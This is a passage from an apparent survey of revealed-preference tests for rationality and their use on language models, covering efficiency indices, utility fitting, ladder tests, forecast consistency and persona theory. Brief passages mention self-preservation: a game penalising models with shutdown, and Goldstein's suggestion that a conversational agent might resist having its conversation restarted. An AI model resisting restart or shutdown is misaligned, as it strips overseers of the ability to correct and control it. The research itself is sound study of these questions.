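The money pump index is also harder to compute. Echenique and his co-authors counted about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles among only 26 purchases per household. In a 2013 comment on their paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed that the average and median over all violations are impractical to compute for large records, and proposed using the largest and smallest values instead.

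A later paper, *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024), proves that the amount a trader can extract from a consumer equals the least, across all utility functions, that the consumer overpays to reach its utility targets. If the consumer's true utility function is one of those that achieve this minimum, an observer can recover it even from choices that do not maximise it, but the observer can't tell from the purchases alone whether that condition holds.

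### What an efficiency index of 0.8 means

Researchers often describe a consumer with an efficiency index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that they never specify what the consumer could have obtained for less. It can't be the same utility, because no utility function fits the choices. Nor can it be the same bundles, because the saving on those can differ between cases with the same index. In Echenique's example of two purchases with an index of 0.8, buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved 35%. The same swap would have saved 20% for the van and drone hours, which also have an index of 0.8.

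Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more exactly. If the index is 0.8, then for any continuous utility function that increases with every good, there is at least one purchase where the agent could have had the same utility for almost 20% less. For some such function, the possible saving is not noticeably above 20% on any purchase. The index therefore describes the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, and does not measure total waste. Echenique recommends this wording, which he took from an earlier version of their note.

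He also denies that the index reliably shows which of two agents is more rational. In one example, two agents each have two sets of tastes. The first uses its usual tastes in nine periods out of ten, while the second switches every period. Both have an index of 0.8, because one conflict between the two sets of tastes affects the index as much as many do. A language model that gave out-of-character answers in a tenth of its conversations could score the same as one that did so in half of them.

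The index also depends on which budgets the experimenter offers. In another of Echenique's examples, an agent with two sets of tastes buys three goods, first under one set and then under the other. Its index is about 0.2 with one pair of price lists, but its choices do not conflict at all when the same prices are assigned to different goods. The usual check on an experiment's design, which simulates random choices, would give the same result for both experiments and so would not reveal this difference.

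There is no natural threshold for how much inconsistency is acceptable. The economist Hal Varian once suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons". Echenique advises researchers to report several measures. Other measures count how many choices the observer must discard before the rest are consistent, or how many options the agent would have to swap in its ranking to make it fit the choices.

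### How easily random choices pass

A good score means little if almost any behaviour would earn one. Suppose a program with no preferences spends its 10 at random on each of the two days in the table, with every division of the money equally likely. Its purchases conflict only if it buys more than 3⅓ van hours on Monday and more than 3⅓ drone hours on Tuesday. Each of these purchases has a probability of 1/3, so the program passes eight times out of nine. If it made ten random purchases on each day, it would pass only about 3% of the time.

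The budgets must also cross, so that each contains some bundles the other doesn't. If prices stayed the same and only the agent's income changed, purchases that spent the whole budget could never conflict. Echenique, Lee and Shum point to this problem in household data, where spending often varies much more than prices do.

Language models make demanding tests easier to run because they can answer thousands of questions at little cost. Chen and colleagues reported an average efficiency index of more than 0.997 for GPT-3.5, but their experiments used two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews thinks richer problems would be more revealing, and suggests having a second model design new ones based on the first model's earlier answers.

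But testing more budgets would not detect every agent without wants. A program that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies the axiom on any set of budgets, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. The observer can find a utility function that predicts what the program will buy, but the function describes a spending rule that does not depend on what the goods are for.

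### Beliefs and utilities together

An agent could report coherent credences and make coherent purchases, yet fail to use its credences when it chooses. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a test of whether an agent's purchases are consistent with combining credences and utilities. The agent divides a budget among tickets, each paying one unit of money in one state and nothing in the others. The observer sees the prices and purchases but not the credences or utilities.

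| | Prices of rain and dry tickets | Rain and dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, first choice | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| First agent, second choice | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Second agent, first choice | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Second agent, second choice | 1, 1 | 8, 0 |

Both agents satisfy Afriat's condition, since neither could have afforded its second purchase at the time of its first. The new test assumes that utility is concave, which means that each additional unit of money adds no more utility than the one before. An agent that maximises expected utility and buys some of every ticket then satisfies

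Cr(s) × u′(xₛ) = λ × pₛ

for each state s, where xₛ is the payment in that state, pₛ the price of its ticket and u′(xₛ) the utility of a little more money there. As before, λ is the value of extra money in the budget.

The first agent buys more rain tickets than dry tickets when they cost twice as much, so it must consider rain at least twice as probable as dry weather. Its second choice implies the reverse. Dividing the equations for each choice and multiplying the results removes the credences and the λs:

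[u′(4)/u′(2)] × [u′(6)/u′(5)] = (2/1) × (2/1) = 4.

Each fraction on the left has the larger payment on top, so concavity makes it at most 1, and the product can't be 4. The choices therefore rule out a single set of credences combined with the same utility for money in rain and dry weather, though a utility function that differs between the two could still explain them.

The second agent first buys equal numbers of dry and rain tickets, although dry tickets cost twice as much. If its utility curve is smooth, it must consider dry weather twice as probable as rain. When the prices become equal, it spends everything on rain tickets, even though rain is less probable and it would value extra money at least as much in dry weather, where it now gets nothing. Separate concave utility functions for the two states cannot explain both choices either.

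The condition extends this cancelling to any number of states and choices. The observer lists pairs of recorded payments, with the larger payment first in each pair. Across the list, each state must appear first as often as second, and so must each choice. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the first payment's ticket by the price of the second's. The condition requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every such list.

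Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies this condition if and only if a single set of positive credences and a single increasing, concave utility function explain every choice. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the condition can be checked by linear programming without trying every list.

An agent with coherent credences and utilities can still fail the test if its utility is not concave. Suppose the second agent needs 2 units of money for a repair or 8 for a far more valuable new battery, and has almost no use for amounts in between. If it considers rain slightly more probable than dry weather, both of its choices maximise expected utility. With 6 units it can guarantee the repair in either weather, and with 8 it can bet everything on the battery.

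Passing the test can also be uninformative. With two states and two choices, Echenique and Saito show that the test cannot distinguish expected utility from maxmin expected utility, a rule that judges each act by the least favourable of several probability distributions. This rule allows behaviour like Ellsberg's pattern, so detecting such behaviour requires more choices or more states.

To measure how badly a record fails the test, Andrews adapts the idea behind the efficiency index. The observer multiplies the larger payment in each pair by e and keeps the pair only if the result still exceeds the smaller payment. The index E is the highest e at which the record passes. The first agent's violation depends on the pairs (4, 2) and (6, 5). The second pair drops out once e falls to 5/6, so E is 5/6. The second agent's violation depends on (8, 2) and (2, 0), so its E is 1/4.

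An earlier index by Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito measures how much credences, prices or the weights on utilities would have to vary between choices to explain the record. This measure seems closer to what an observer of beliefs wants to know, but it depends only on how the payments rank by size. If the first agent had bought 5.01 dry tickets on the second occasion instead of 6, the earlier index would not change, while E would rise to almost 1. Andrews prefers E for training because it changes gradually with the agent's choices.

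### Whether anyone has tested language models this way

Andrews wrote in August 2026 that nobody seemed to have run a revealed-preference test of subjective expected utility on language models. This still appears to be true in early December. The closest work, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), assumes that a model's choices follow expected utility with some randomness, and estimates how closely they follow it. Helzner applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and urns like Ellsberg's. With realistic amounts of data, the method can estimate how closely choices follow expected utility, and do it well, but it reveals little about the credences and utilities, because changes in one can compensate for changes in the other. It also can't show that choices lack the expected utility form, because it assumes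 they have it.

Other recent studies do not infer models' credences from their choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask models to report their probabilities and then infer from their choices how they weigh different errors. Buchanan and Foster describe each portfolio by its average return and its risk, so there are no unknown states for a model to have credences about. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which models choose from 8,807 menus of watches. The experiment tests whether their choice frequencies could come from a mixture of rankings, and does not involve beliefs.

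Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on people and found, in *Ever since Ellsberg*, that choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known, although individuals varied considerably. Similar experiments could be run on language models by asking them to divide a budget between states of the world at many different prices.

### Penalising inconsistency in training

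Andrews proposes using the three measures to train models as well as to evaluate them. A developer would generate artificial betting and budget problems, collect the model's answers and penalise it by L, by 1 minus the efficiency index or by 1 − E. The developer would not need an answer key or human ratings. The developer could also describe the same problem in several ways and test all the answers together, which would penalise the model for choosing differently when only the wording changed.

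If the penalty fell to zero, the theorems would guarantee that some credences, some utility function or both explained the model's answers to those problems, though not necessarily its choices elsewhere. A model could also avoid the penalty by following a trivial rule, such as always dividing its budget equally, so the developer would need other training signals to keep its answers useful.

Andrews adds that the choice of axioms matters. Training a model to maximise subjective expected utility would remove Ellsberg's pattern, though some people think an AI system should be cautious when it doesn't know the odds. The penalties also wouldn't correct bad aims, which he warns a coherent model may have. A medical agent that consistently valued short consultations above its patients' recovery could score perfectly on all three measures.

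## Whether language models choose as if they had a utility function

Chen and colleagues' budget experiments with GPT-3.5 in 2023 were early evidence that language models can choose consistently. Mazeika and colleagues considered such tests too narrow, and in 2025 they had models compare very different kinds of outcomes. They concluded that large models' preferences are coherent enough for a utility function to describe. Later experiments have confirmed parts of this result and cast doubt on others.

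### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, each described in one sentence. These outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the pairs whose answers would be most informative. They asked about each pair in both orders and merged the answers, which hides any bias towards the option listed first and makes the models look somewhat more coherent than their raw answers. They then fitted a random utility model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average.

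Larger models were more decisive and gave more consistent answers across different wordings. The researchers treat this as a sign of completeness, but note that a decisive model's preferences could still be arranged at random.

The researchers drew three outcomes at random and calculated how likely the model's choices among them were to form a cycle. If a model chose at random between each pair, a cycle would occur a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the probability was below 1%. Larger models' fitted utilities also more accurately predicted choices that had not been used to fit them.

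### Lotteries, free answers and internal activity

Expected utility theory requires more than a ranking without cycles, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility a model assigned to each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, both for these lotteries and for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The models valued that event at roughly the average utility of the possible winners.

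The distances between the fitted utilities come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory derives them from choices between lotteries. The experiment is therefore a demanding test of whether the two ways of measuring distance agree. But the average gap could be small even if the model's choices followed a pattern like Allais's, because that pattern requires only a slight departure from expected utility on the relevant lotteries.

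The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities help predict answers outside the forced-choice format.

Finally, they trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while the model reads a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. These models therefore encode information about an outcome's utility before they see the alternative, but the probes cannot show whether the models use it to choose.

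GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. They calculated this rate by fitting a curve to the model's utilities for different numbers of lives in each country, so the rate means little unless those utilities are consistent across many comparisons.

### Ladders

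Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models still prefer an option after it improves. If a model would rather have a human be happy for ten minutes than save an alligator, it should not switch to saving the alligator when the human would be even happier.

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. In the ladder for human happiness, shown in their slides, the lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, the fourth is the original "A human is happy for ten minutes", and the seventh is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

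The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. The seven win rates for each ladder and statement form a curve, which should never fall from one step to the next. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

When two steps of the same ladder appeared side by side, the models chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. Yet when the steps were compared with something outside the ladder, on average only 59.5% of the win-rate curves never fell as the steps rose. This share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator, the ladder's win rate dropped between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh.

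The ladders have flaws. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and its verdict was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 ladders, but the researchers did not reject ladders for this. Opus 4.6 wrote every step except the fourth, which in the happiness ladder is much shorter than its neighbours, so a drop there may be a reaction to style. These flaws do not explain the failures, though. If a model has a utility function and prefers the fourth step to the third when it sees both, it should not choose the third more often against the same alligator, however else the two sentences differ.

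### Whether one small dip decides the result

A curve fails this test if the win rate falls at even one step, for example from 0.50 to 0.48. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not falling, only about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average result. A model can therefore score low even if it gets most steps right.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this criticism and reported other measures. One is the share of the variation in win rates explained by the best-fitting curve that never changes direction. The average was 93%, so most dips seem to be small. But the curve can fall or rise, so a model whose win rates fell with every improvement could also score 100%.

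Another measure tests for a rising trend across the 20 answers at each step, and the trend was significant for 77.2% of curves. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, 86.1% of curves had a significant rise, but only 25.3% never fell, as the strict test requires. At least 60.8% of its curves therefore rose overall but failed the strict test because of a dip.

The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always prefers the alligator, however happy the human becomes, gets a win rate of zero at all seven steps. Such a model may be coherent, since an alligator's life could outweigh any ten minutes of happiness, but the curve gives no evidence that it distinguishes more happiness from less. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best strict score, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, the lowest share of any model. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed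 without a significant rise.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant rise, reasoning off | Significant rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
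| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent. With reasoning, the strict score rose in five of the six models, most in the smallest GPT-5.4 model, but fell in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. In all six, a smaller share of curves rose significantly. Reasoning may therefore improve the strict score partly by making curves flatter, for instance if a model keeps choosing the same side of a comparison.

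Model size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

They also argue that models are least coherent on topics where people disagree, because the training text contains the disagreement. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. But these figures come from only four ladders for life and species, one for religion and three for personal freedom.

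It is unclear how many dips are real reversals and how many are chance. At a temperature of zero, the ten repetitions in each order are almost the same answer copied ten times, so treating them as separate observations makes trends look more certain than they are. Ajayi and colleagues define one measure that resamples the answers to test whether chance could explain a dip and another that counts only statistically clear reversals, but they report no results for either. The base model's score is especially hard to interpret because they attribute it to a strong trend in the wrong direction, yet their trend test, which they say counts only rises, is significant for 87.4% of that model's curves.

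### How few cycles and many failed ladders can both occur

Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are usually far apart in value. A model with only rough preferences can still rank them correctly, and mistakes between outcomes of similar value rarely produce a preference cycle.

Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes but chooses at random between any two that are within 40 places of each other. It then answers about 15% of all pairs at random. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if at least two of the three comparisons between them are random, which is true of about 3.5% of triples. A quarter of those become cycles, so the model's cycle rate is about 0.9%, below the 1% that the largest models reached.

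The ladder test is designed to detect this kind of weakness by placing neighbouring steps close together. If the fixed statement is within 40 places of all seven steps, the coin decides every comparison and the curve almost certainly dips. The curve is flat and passes if the statement is much better or much worse than every step.

Coin flips of this kind would make only about 15% of curves fail, but the models failed on about 40%. Many of the other failures may be dips that do not reverse a preference. If a model chooses one step over the alligator 18 times out of 20 and the next step 17 times out of 20, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both steps to the alligator and no cycle arises. The two studies also tested different models.

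The near-perfect results within ladders are consistent with this. Neighbouring steps describe the same situation and differ mainly in one respect, so it is easy to see which is better. A model must weigh unlike things to compare either step with an alligator's life, and its judgement may vary by more than the difference between the steps. In that case, an observer can trust a fitted utility function to distinguish outcomes that are far apart, but can infer little from small differences in utility.

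### Choices that lead to work

All these outcomes were imaginary, but Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between questions in 900 pairs, drawn from ten categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. In another, each chose between professional tasks from nine industries, in 720 pairs. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, without telling the models in advance.

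The models had strong preferences. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. A model would typically choose a question from the most popular category over one from the least popular about 97% of the time.

More capable models had fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67. But each triple contained questions from three different categories, so a model could avoid most cycles by ranking the ten categories and ignoring the questions' details. Like random triples of outcomes, these triples provide little evidence about close comparisons.

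Position bias also affected the result. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose between two professional tasks that it would otherwise have chosen equally often, the odds were 257 to 1 in favour of the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards the second. Models that reason before they answer were much less biased. On the professional tasks, their average bias corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for the other models.

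When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and on a measure that uses only the models' rank order it was no longer statistically significant. The correlation for professional tasks weakened to −0.25, which is not significant either. They prefer the results for all the models because they consider intransitive choices incoherent whatever causes them. That describes the behaviour fairly, but an observer can cancel a position bias by presenting the options in both orders, and may then find a consistent ranking. If a cycle remains after this correction, no ranking fits the choices.

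GPT-5.4, one of the two most capable models in this experiment, dates from March 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, and a trend across 20 older models is weak evidence about the newer ones.

According to Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) has a model play a game in which it tries to earn points but is penalised, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum. A model that cares about the penalty should give up some points to avoid it. These trade-offs can show how much one thing matters to a model relative to another, which a ranking cannot. But any shutdown happens only in the game, so a model that accepts it may still care about real shutdown.

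### Rankings that do not motivate

If a utility function describes a model's preferences, the model should try harder when more is at stake. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with seven models. It first fits utilities to each model's choices between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals and adopting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

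The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered.

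| Contrast | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. Even when promised that 1,000 lives would be saved, the models wrote no better essays than in a competition with no stated prize.

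The effort instruction shows that these models were not already doing their best. This rules out one explanation for writing equally well for a high-ranked prize and a modest one, that the models didn't mind effort and so did their best for any outcome they wanted. Another possible explanation is that they ignored the sponsor as an obvious fiction. The harmful outcomes are evidence against this, because they made the work worse. But models are trained so heavily to avoid harm that they may react to harmful content whether or not they believe in the sponsor.

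*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is right about effort on writing tasks, but a preference can do harm without motivating the model. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients to treat first, a bias about nationality can matter even if the model puts no special effort into its answer. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted carried over imperfectly to open-ended questions about what to choose. So far, the evidence supports utilities as summaries of a model's choices more than as descriptions of goals it pursues by any means available.

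### The axioms of choice under risk

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, using questions designed for each axiom. They scored each model by how often its answers satisfied the axioms. Models that reason before answering did consistently better, while the others often failed basic requirements. The researchers therefore fitted utility curves only to the reasoning models, and they consider it unfounded to use the others in economic settings.

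When it reasoned before choosing, a small model called Qwen3-4B was nearly risk-neutral. It took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure amount. Its utility for money was close to proportional to the amount, and it weighted outcomes by nearly their stated probabilities. By contrast, according to Wang and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all the models they tested, to very different degrees.

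Risk neutrality is coherent, but if a model calculates averages in its reasoning, its risk neutrality may show only that it treats the question as an exercise with a correct answer. For example, a related model, Qwen3-8B, was offered $20 or $30 in one transcript. It wrote that it cannot receive money and concluded that "Indifferent" was probably the right response, but then answered that it preferred the $30. That choice is rational, but it does not follow from the model's reasoning.

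Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known even chance of winning to a bet with unknown odds. This preference resembles half of Ellsberg's pattern. By itself it breaks no axiom, because the model might believe that the unknown odds are worse than even.

### Stated forecasts and sure losses

Beliefs can be incoherent even if an agent's ranking of outcomes is flawless. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out conditions for testing a model's forecasts before anyone knows what will happen. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event cannot be more probable than something it implies. For any two events P and Q,

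P(P) + P(Q) = P(P or Q) + P(P and Q).

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a recession, 0.5 to a rate cut and 0.2 to both happening, it must assign 0.8 to "a recession or a rate cut" to be coherent.

A forecaster that breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book. Andrews cites research showing that language models can be directly exploited by Dutch books and money pumps. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of both by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, whose title describes them as vulnerabilities that rationality can correct. Both require an agent that considers each deal separately, as a model must when it answers every question in a fresh conversation.

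### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

Yamin and colleagues found a way to test, without assuming anything about a model's utilities, whether its reported probabilities explain its decisions. They described patients to a model and asked it in one conversation how probable a disease was. In another, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If the reported probability reflected all the model's information about each patient, the disease should be about equally common in both groups. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 turn out to have the disease, the decisions reflect information that the report left out. No utilities could explain this, because utilities affect the probability at which the model diagnoses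 the disease, not which patients with the same probability it diagnoses.

The researchers ran the test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed, but by different amounts. When the researchers predicted who was ill from the model's reported probability, adding the model's decision reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others.

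A model can fail the test without hiding what it believes. If its answers vary from one conversation to the next, a single report is a noisy measurement of whatever guides its decisions, and the decision will contain some information that the report does not. Passing the test would not prove that a report is sincere either, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

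They also checked whether, when the reported probability of disease rises, a model shifts, as it should, towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly showed this shift, and six more were compatible with it. Only Llama on children's fevers shifted in the opposite direction.

In a third test, the researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease, with one detail about the patient missing. They then asked for the probability given each possible value of that detail, and for how likely each value was. The average of these separate probabilities, weighted by how likely each value was, should equal the first answer. The models usually missed by much more than a statistical program trained on the real data, and no model was consistently the best. Models whose reports explained their decisions well did not necessarily do well on this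 test, so one kind of consistency is not evidence of the other.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for the strongest models. It estimates a single underlying belief from a model's many answers about each case. For the best models, asking directly for the probability just once recovers over 90% of that estimate's predictive power. The share is significantly lower for weak models, and their estimated beliefs are also much less coherently related to what they do. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a reasonable first step towards working out what it values, provided that the observer checks the answer against the model's decisions.

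## Whether the preferences belong to the model, the conversation or the role

Choices can be inconsistent only if the same agent made them. If one person prefers tea to coffee and another prefers coffee to tea, neither has made a mistake. Most experiments on language models collect answers from thousands of separate conversations and treat them as the choices of one agent. But a single model can run many conversations at once and play a different role in each.

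### Candidates for the agent

The broadest candidate is the trained model, the fixed set of numbers that turns any text into probabilities for the next token. Developers usually want to know about the model, because that is what they release. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users instead talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that he rejects the model partly because it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one chip can process many conversations in parallel and a conversation can move between data centres.

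Beckmann and Butlin think the literature has neglected personas. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour that an observer can recognise again and describe as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The main example is the helpful assistant that developers train chatbots to be. The same persona can appear in many conversations, and one conversation can contain several, for instance when a user's prompts get past the assistant's safeguards and it starts to act like a different character. The philosopher Jonathan Birch considers such characters illusions in the user's mind, but Keeling and Street (2026) disagree.

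Some evidence for personas comes from models' internal activity. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern in this activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the same pattern becomes strong for phishing. An observer who infers utilities from a model's internal activity may therefore be measuring the active persona's preferences.

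The observer should choose the candidate before seeing the choices, as with the description of outcomes. An observer who instead picked whichever candidate made the choices look coherent could count each answer as the work of a separate agent, and no agent would ever contradict itself. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman come close to this approach, since they look for entities whose behaviour fits simple, coherent beliefs and desires, but they add that the observer must not divide the system too finely.

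### How predicting text can produce a cycle

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the model as a whole can never be fully coherent, however large it becomes. The argument has four premises:

- A language model selects its answer by how probable the answer is as a continuation of the text. It either takes the most probable answer or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
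- In an ideally rational model, these probabilities track meaning. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 after "Is A true?", then "no" has a probability of 0.7 after "Is A not true?"
- The model spreads its probability over several views about how likely things are and which options are preferable, and no view gets as much as half.
- Each question comes in a separate conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

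Suppose the model spreads its probability over four rankings of three actions.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When someone asks the model to choose between A and B, the answer "A" has a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because the first and third rankings put A ahead. By the same addition, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.6 to 0.4. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle, even though every ranking in the table is transitive.

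Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose A and B are events that can't both happen, and the model gives some probability to each of three views about them.

| Probability of the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The figure for "A or B" is 30% because two of the views agree on it and together outweigh the other. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at these prices, it buys the bets on A and B for $70 in total, sells the bet on "A or B" for $30 and loses $40 whatever happens.

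Goldstein points out that a person with the same uncertainty would average the views. The average chances are 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly. An observer can estimate these averages by asking the model each question many times with random sampling. In this example, the probabilities behind the answers yield a coherent credence when averaged, and the incoherence comes from how the model selects what to report. Rankings are harder to repair because they record only the order of the options.

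Uncertainty between rankings does not always produce a cycle. If the rankings were A, B, C with probability 0.4, B, A, C with 0.3 and B, C, A with 0.3, the model would choose B over A, B over C and A over C, which gives the consistent ranking B, A, C. Goldstein assumes that a model will be uncertain between enough different rankings for some set of three options to form a cycle. He leaves open how often this happens, and notes that it depends on whether the rankings largely agree. The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models suggest that the rankings do largely agree, at least for very different outcomes.

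### Whether the premises hold

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it by reinforcement, which makes answers more probable if they earn a reward. This changes what the probabilities mean, although Goldstein sets reinforcement aside as irrelevant because the model still selects its output by probability. A high probability for "A" may now reflect the reward for answering "A" instead of an estimate of what a writer would say next.

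Reinforcement can also remove the uncertainty. If a developer penalises each forecast by the square of its error, the best answer for event A in the example above is 21%, and a model that learned this well would give it almost every time. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding models for accurate forecasts also made the forecasts less exploitable, although the reward did not target consistency.

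Goldstein argues that a model would get worse at predicting text if it became coherent by putting all its probability on one answer, or by letting its probabilities depart from the meaning of the text. People disagree about likelihoods, so a good predictor must spread its probability over several answers, and training also penalises extreme predictions. This is a good reason to expect incoherence from a model that has only learned to predict text, but a much weaker one for a model that developers reward for something else.

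Goldstein accepts that the premise about separate conversations is easier to avoid. If a model has already given 30% for A and 40% for B in a conversation, it can use both figures to answer 70% for "A or B". He concludes that a conversation might contain a coherent agent even if the model as a whole is not one.

Such an agent's preferences can depend on which question comes first. Suppose the model with the four rankings rules out any ranking that conflicts with an answer it has given. If the first question is between A and B, it chooses A. This leaves A, B, C at 0.4 and C, A, B at 0.2, so it next chooses B over C and settles on A, B, C. If the first question is between A and C, it chooses C. This rules out A, B, C, and two of the three remaining rankings put B above A, so it next chooses B over A. The model therefore ranks A first in one conversation and last in the other, although its answers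 within each conversation are coherent. Goldstein adds that such an agent might resist having its conversation restarted, because its successor could have quite different goals.

Alternatively, the model may have coherent beliefs that its outputs don't reveal. Researchers have trained probes to estimate from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the estimate sometimes differs from what the model writes. Goldstein replies that a belief must combine with desires to guide action, whereas a language model selects words by their probability. Probability also behaves differently from expected value. For events that can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but its expected value is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

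He concedes that a network could in principle learn to calculate expected values internally and set its output probabilities to match, but he argues that it still could not avoid incoherent bets. This follows only if the output probabilities must stay spread across several answers. A network that had calculated which bet was best could give that answer a probability close to 1, and its choices would then be as coherent as its calculations.

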